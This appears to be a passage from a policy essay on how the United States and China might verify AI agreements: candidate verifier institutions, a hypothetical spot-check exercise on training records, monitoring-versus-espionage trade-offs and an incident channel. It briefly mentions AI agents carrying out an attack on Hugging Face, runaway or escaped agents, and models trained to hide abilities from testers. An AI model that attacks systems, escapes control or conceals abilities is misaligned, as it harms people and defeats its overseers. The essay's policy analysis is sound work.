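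### What the laboratories would add

The best argument for the laboratories is their experience with monitoring equipment. A box that records traffic between AI chips would need the same certification and authentication as a treaty seal or an information barrier, and the laboratories are among the few organisations that have worked on that problem for decades. Sandia's engineers have built and attacked treaty-monitoring devices, and people at Los Alamos know from AVNG how an honest fault can look like cheating.

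The laboratories' other advantage is their secure buildings. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires a place that can hold weapons secrets, which a university cannot offer. The laboratories could also let inspectors practise in a real computing centre, much as they tested the monitoring system for Votkinsk beside Sandia before it went to Russia.

The laboratories' knowledge of AI itself is weaker. They had helped to invent the missile technology they assessed in the Soviet Union, but companies invented today's leading AI models and still own them. In 2025 Los Alamos arranged for OpenAI to install its models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*. That November, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers connected with Los Alamos, complained in *Preserving Security in a World with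 Powerful AI* that the country could hardly use the most powerful models for a broad range of defence work, mostly because it lacked computing infrastructure and a quick way to buy the models. A laboratory can test these models if a company gives it access, but it is much less likely to know how a developer might train one to hide an ability.

More funding may narrow this gap. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million to develop AI models through its laboratories together with industry. But the more successful such programmes are, the more the laboratories will have to lose from a limit on AI. Generous and colleagues want an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would search for military breakthroughs and for threats that rivals might discover the same way.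 They also support some restraint, recommending confidence-building measures on military AI. But if Washington and Beijing agreed to declare large training runs, the United States would have to declare any large enough run at that facility. Los Alamos would then be advising on how to inspect China's computers while facing Chinese inspectors' questions about its own.

The nuclear laboratories had a similar conflict of interest over test bans. The objection is perhaps stronger for AI, because many people outside the laboratories understand it, whereas defenders of the laboratories' role in test bans could argue that nobody else understood warheads.

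Chinese officials would have their own reasons to be cautious. Anyone they sent to Albuquerque would be visiting an organisation that engineers nuclear weapons, and the last programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended with accusations of spying. An American delegation would be equally nervous about visiting Mianyang. Each government could worry about what the other's scientists might learn, even if it believed they were honest.

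### Who else could do it?

No other institution has everything that verification needs either:

| Institution | Main strength | Main weakness between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | Treaty equipment and secure sites | They build weapons, and now AI, for one side |
| AI security institutes | Practice in testing leading models | They belong to governments and have little experience of hostile hosts |
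| AI companies | The models and the best engineers | They would be judging themselves or their competitors |
| Universities and independent centres | They can meet a rival's experts with less formality | Few have large computing centres or access to secrets |
| An international body | It could answer to both sides | None exists for this, and it would take years to build |

AI institutes are the obvious choice for capability evaluations. AISI and CAISI have run more demanding tests of leading models than any the laboratories have made public, and they know how much the results depend on the testers' effort. But neither has had to test a model whose owner was trying to deceive the testers on behalf of a foreign government.

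Verification needs the companies' help, because nobody else can explain how their systems work. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo, which sells verification technology and so could benefit if the government agrees. But companies should not judge their own compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors they choose. This dependence would be a more serious weakness between rival states.

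Universities and independent centres are better than national laboratories at convening meetings. On 5 December 2025, American and Chinese non-government experts met in Vienna to discuss AI and nuclear energy. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy organised the meeting with a Californian institute and a Viennese disarmament centre, on the margins of a larger symposium, according to its *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). The subject was cooperation on energy, which is very different from inspecting each other's computers, but the meeting shows that a European centre can bring both sides together without asking either to visit a weapons laboratory.

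Over the longer term, an international body might be the most credible verifier. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines how each of the IAEA's tools could apply to AI. But the IAEA took decades to acquire its inspectors, laboratories and legal powers, and an AI agency would start with none of them. Camp and Bachman recount that a United Nations advisory group recommended a small AI office in 2024 but did not endorse an agency modelled on the IAEA. They expect the Trump administration to resist giving an international organisation power over American companies.

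Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms-control research, working with diplomats and verification specialists. They argue that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while researchers have no comparable way to predict whether an AI system will do harm. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, so the proposal comes from within the national laboratories. Their argument is strongest when applied to predicting what a model will do. Physical measurement works well for counting the chips in a building or checking whether someone has opened a sealed box, so nuclear verification specialists should probably lead those tasks.

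### Who would sit across the table?

China has several possible counterparts to the American national laboratories. The China Academy of Engineering Physics most resembles an American weapons laboratory and has the relevant experience with classified measurements, but it is probably the worst one to start with. The United States has restricted exports to it since 1997, so even lending it a rack of AI chips for a test could be difficult.

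The China Institute of Atomic Energy and the nuclear security centre in Beijing would be easier partners, since both have already worked with Americans. Their staff know how to protect a vault and keep track of what is in it, but they would need help with AI.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has the longest record of discussing AI policy with Americans. It published an interim report on one of these dialogues in 2024. Camp and Bachman describe an offshoot that works through hypothetical military uses of AI to develop rules for AI weapons. A university centre like this can explore an idea and pass it to officials, but it cannot give inspectors access to a data centre.

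The better candidates for technical work are probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that both builds and tests models, and the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, formed in early 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory, so an agreement with it might not bind any ministry. American negotiators would need to ask early who could approve the use of equipment and the release of results.

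### An illustration of a first joint exercise

The following exercise, which nobody has agreed to, illustrates how the two sides could divide the work so that each institution does what it is good at and no secrets are at risk.

The exercise would test whether inspectors can catch a false record of a training run. The teams would use 64 ordinary AI chips at a university in a third country, such as Switzerland, with a small published model and public data. Each run would last a day, and the host team would save the model often enough to divide the run into 200 stretches. Before each run, the umpire would toss a coin and secretly tell the hosts either to keep honest records or to falsify the records for ten of the 200 stretches.

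The inspectors would then choose 40 stretches at random and repeat them on the same chips, which would take about five hours. If repeating a stretch always exposes a false record, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. After six runs the teams would swap places, as the British and Norwegians did. Inspectors who guessed would judge at least ten of the 12 runs correctly only about 2% of the time, so a score of ten or more would be fairly good evidence that the method works.

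| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model and keep the records | University engineers, with advice from a company | Tsinghua University |
| Inspect the other side's runs | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Write the rules for seals, access and anomalies | Former treaty inspectors and Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center | Staff from the nuclear security centre in Beijing |
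| Try to defeat the monitoring equipment | Sandia, at home | An institute of China's choice, at home |
| Act as umpire and publish the results | An independent centre in Geneva or Vienna | The same centre |

The weapons laboratories would have a limited but difficult job. The umpire would buy ten identical devices that record the chips' network traffic from a supplier in a third country. Each side would pick three at random to take home and pull apart, leaving four for the exercise. If somebody had tampered with five of the ten, each side would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. If they had tampered with just one, the chance would be only 30%, so the laboratories would also have to look for faults in the shared design.

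Sandia's engineers would never need to enter a Chinese laboratory or let Chinese visitors into their own. The difficulty would be in reporting the weaknesses each side found, because either might keep a useful one secret to exploit later. The umpire could plant a known flaw in the devices and see whether both laboratories reported it, although a careful laboratory could report that flaw and conceal another.

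## Would Washington and Beijing accept monitoring of AI?

Even a small exercise with 64 chips in Switzerland would need permission from both governments. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to let the other check anything.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the official American account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The promise was probably easy to make,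 since neither country seems to want a computer to launch its missiles. It would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would have to examine software inside the other side's nuclear command system.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to base relations on fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists in a forum hosted by Stanford University were more doubtful about the new channels for dialogue.

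The main agreement came in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, when the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives much the same terms as the White House, which calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's Commerce Ministry counts this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

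The September agreement has no verification provisions. Lonergan points out that it also has no enforcement mechanism, and therefore treats it as a set of confidence-building measures, not arms control. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

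Running the dialogue through the trade talks is convenient because Bessent and He already meet regularly. But it also ties AI to tariffs, so a trade dispute over soybeans, for example, could interrupt talks about runaway AI agents. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### Did the November session take place?

The two governments had promised another session by November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

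Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a list of participants or a joint document. The presidents' conversation may have replaced the session, or officials may have met without publicity.

The two sides' accounts of the conversation differ in emphasis. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control,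 but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

None of this could yet support a monitoring system. In terms of Sandia's four-step method, the two governments have started to discuss the context but have not written measurable provisions.

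### Why access can be dangerous

States could save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this mainly to the problem of monitoring. Inspectors need enough access to establish that the host state is complying, but the same access may show the inspecting state how to defeat the host in a war. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

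Even a government with no banned weapons can have good reason to keep inspectors out, and Iraq is a clear example. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had no such weapons, United Nations inspectors had to be able to enter almost any building, including those used to protect him. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

The parties can agree on monitoring only if the least access that would satisfy the inspecting state is below the most that the host can safely allow. Negotiators of missile treaties sometimes found a level of access that met both conditions. For example, inspectors could tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 by counting neutrons outside the missile's canister, which revealed little about either warhead.

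A list of AI data centres and their power connections would help a rival count chips, and in a war it would help the rival choose targets. Declaring the very large sites would reveal little, since satellites can already find them. China would have a second reason to keep its chip inventory secret, because an accurate count would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and serial numbers might expose smugglers. An agreement could forbid the United States to use the inventory to enforce export controls, but Beijing could not verify that it was complying.

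### Better analysis helps the inspector and the spy

Daley applies this argument to his hypothetical agreement to declare large training runs. He expects better AI to sharpen the trade-off, because the analysis that helps monitors detect a violation also helps them infer things the host never agreed to reveal.

Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips reports its power use every hour, giving the other side 2,160 readings over a 90-day run. Mediocre analysis might show only that the site was busy. An analysis good enough to expose an undeclared run might also reveal when the declared runs started, how often they crashed and how fast the engineers recovered, from which a rival could learn a lot about the laboratory's competence.

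Better analysis could also work in the host's favour. If monitors learned to detect a hidden run from daily totals, the parties could cut the 2,160 readings to 90. But the host does not know how good its rival's analysis is, and it cannot take back readings it has already handed over. The rival could store them and re-examine them in 2030 with a much better model. The gamma-ray spectrum of the *Slava*'s warhead may be an early example of this risk.

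Equipment that releases only a yes-or-no answer would limit this danger. But Daley argues that each remedy can make another problem worse. If the host reveals less, the inspecting state has more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. The host will then see more risk and want to reveal still less.

Talks could plausibly fail this way, though the spiral need not continue forever. Governments can decide to tolerate some doubt, as they did under the INF Treaty, whose inspections ran their full course with a neutron detector that could not prove a warhead was genuine. They may find that harder with AI. The earlier treaties rested partly on both sides accepting rough parity and mutual vulnerability, and Daley warns that a race for a lasting monopoly may not provide that basis.

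### Would the leading country sign?

A state that expects to win the race gives up something valuable when it warns its rival. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose a government values a lasting AI monopoly of its own at 100 and would regard its rival's monopoly as a loss of 100. It thinks its own chance of getting one is *p* and its rival's is *r*. Assume that monitoring would give both sides enough warning to prevent either monopoly. It would also save the government 10 by making panicked emergency programmes unnecessary, and cost it 4 in leaked secrets. The net gain from joining is:

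$$G = 10 - 4 + 100(r - p)$$

The government gains only if its own chance exceeds its rival's by less than six percentage points:

| Own chance of a monopoly | Rival's chance | Net gain from monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | −9 |
| 15% | 10% | +1 |
| 10% | 10% | +6 |
| 5% | 20% | +21 |

A government that is clearly ahead therefore stays out, while one that is clearly behind is keen to join. If both think the race is close, both gain from joining. An agreement is least likely when each side is confident that it is ahead. If both governments put their own chance at 20% and the other's at 5%, both refuse, though at least one of them must be badly wrong. Raising the damage done by leaks from 4 to 9 would shrink the largest lead at which a government would still join from six points to one.

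Both sides show signs of such confidence. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was probably many years behind in making its own AI chips, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had sought talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Neither statement is a government's private estimate, and politicians have reasons to sound confident in public.

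Jointly chosen tests could reduce disputes like the one over how far DeepSeek V4 lagged behind American models. But if the tests confirmed a large American lead, Washington would have less reason to sign an agreement.

### What each side suspects

Americans who oppose cooperation could argue that China would use limits to catch up. A cap on training would hold back the leading American companies while Chinese ones closed the gap. Violations would also be easier to hide in China, where the press and potential whistleblowers have much less freedom, so the same rules could constrain the United States more in practice.

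The argument gives good reason to reject a limit that neither side can verify, but it is less convincing as a description of what Beijing has been asking for. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported in *US Willing to Discuss "Common Risks" of AI With China* that in September China's Foreign Ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development and warned against "spreading panic". A government trying to trap its rival in a freeze would probably have welcomed those calls.

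Chinese suspicions centre on export controls. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip that China could buy with a licence. The Chinese commentators described by Asia Times expected more restrictions, which they thought would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. They could easily see an American proposal to count Chinese chips as another way to restrict China's access to them.

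Beijing has also treated American monitoring technology as a possible espionage tool. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing would therefore start out distrusting the location checks that American researchers propose, especially if only American companies could inspect the software.

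The controls make monitoring technically harder as well. Bessent said Chinese orders for the H200 were few because China was trying to build its own chips. The more it succeeds, the less outsiders will learn from tracking chips at Nvidia or TSMC. Blocking Chinese access to rented computing abroad may also move Chinese training runs into domestic data centres, where foreign monitors have no access. The restrictions may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but Washington would lose some information about what China can do.

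Americans fear espionage too. Accusations of spying helped to end the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. The Shenzhen summit took place during another scandal, over an alleged Chinese spy and Nvidia's chief executive, who had abruptly resigned. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents' warmth despite the scandal, and Bessent said the allegations did not come up in their meeting. An American official who proposed inviting Chinese engineers into a data centre that month would have faced opposition in Congress.

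### Which kinds of cooperation would leak least?

Technical cooperation can also spread technology without any spying. Engineers who explain why a safety method works may show their colleagues how to train a better model. The risk depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares subjects by whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals.

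The same three questions can be put to the kinds of exchange that Washington and Beijing might consider:

| What they would share | Could it improve a rival's models? | Could it expose secrets? | Could it help a rival do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of serious incidents | Hardly | Somewhat, by showing what failed | Somewhat, if the weakness is still open |
| Designs for monitoring equipment | Hardly | Little, since both sides must examine them anyway | Yes, if someone hides a flaw in equipment that goes into a data centre |
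| General advice on testing models | Somewhat, because better elicitation also helps developers | Somewhat | A little |
| Test questions about weapons or hacking | Yes, if developers train on them | Yes | Yes |

Monitoring equipment does well on the first two questions, which supports Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion. Its main danger comes when someone installs it, so American and Chinese teams could develop a tamper-evident box together in a university long before either government had to decide whether to let one into a real data centre.

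Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is riskier than it sounds. Telling China that a hacking test should allow 50 attempts is harmless, but explaining which prompts and tools get the best performance out of a model would help anyone who wanted to use that model for an attack. Officials would need to decide in advance which kinds of information the exchange covers.

### Starting with an incident channel

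Lonergan recommends judging the September agreement by whether it reduces misunderstanding, since it was never going to restrain either country's AI programme. She supports confidence-building because two rivals can want to reduce misunderstanding even while they compete. China warned in an official paper in 2021 that military AI might deepen strategic miscalculation, and American officials have similar worries.

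The Cold War offers some evidence that modest steps can lead to monitoring. At Helsinki in 1975, states promised to announce large troop manoeuvres, which gave governments something specific to check. At Stockholm in 1986, they doubled the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, and let other members send inspectors whom the host could not refuse. But Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, which may also explain the change. The move from notices to inspections also took 11 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

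The incident channel could be useful sooner. In September Bessent listed runaway AI agents and non-state actors among the risks he wanted the two sides to discuss, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says China and US to Hold Further AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen* (2026). He also mentioned a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and blamed the management of OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. If such agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for a US government operation. Washington could have used the channel to explain quickly what had happened and whether OpenAI had stopped the agents.

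For that to work, the two governments would first have to agree on which events require a message. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement is a useful model. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. An AI version might require a message when a developer loses control of a model that has reached networks in the other country, or when someone steals a model above an agreed level of hacking ability. A much broader requirement, such as reporting "any serious AI failure", would either produce too many messages or leave each side free to ignore the requirement.

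They would also need to be able to doubt a message without ignoring it, because a state that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could claim that an agent had escaped. As a partial safeguard, the sender could include a hash of the agent's activity logs in its first message, which would expose any later changes to the logs. The hash could not prove that the logs were genuine to begin with, but inventing consistent logs within an hour or two of an attack would be harder than doing so over a month.

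A channel used only in emergencies may also go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Routine messages would help keep such lines working. The risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 handled ordinary treaty notices, so staff on each side were used to answering.

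The AI channel could do the same with notices of large training runs. At first nobody would verify them, but each government could compare them with satellite images and other intelligence. If the notices mostly matched what it saw, it would have a little more reason to consider closer monitoring. If they did not, it would have learned that without giving up much.

### The developers' request

The AI developers who asked Washington in July 2026 for tools to pace development may have done so because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing business to a rival. No American company can inspect a Chinese one, but verification would allow each to slow down on the condition that the others did too.

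The administration and the Chinese Foreign Ministry have both rejected calls to slow down. Bessent thinks AI companies are responsible for what they build and can slow their own work whenever they like. His argument answers companies that want the government to take the blame for their accidents, but it doesn't help a company that is afraid of being overtaken if it slows down. Both governments also have reason to be wary of the companies' motives, because a common limit could protect today's leading companies from newer competitors.

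Monitoring tools are a smaller request than a slowdown, however. A president who opposes any limit on AI today could still fund a device that checks training records, just as the United States funded research on detecting underground nuclear tests long before it agreed to stop testing. Harack and colleagues estimated that the tools would take five years. If that is roughly right, waiting for a political agreement before starting work would leave negotiators without the tools when they needed them.

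Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs and the trade truce will probably take up most of their time, but naming the offices that will answer the incident channel and sending one test message through it would require little from either of them.
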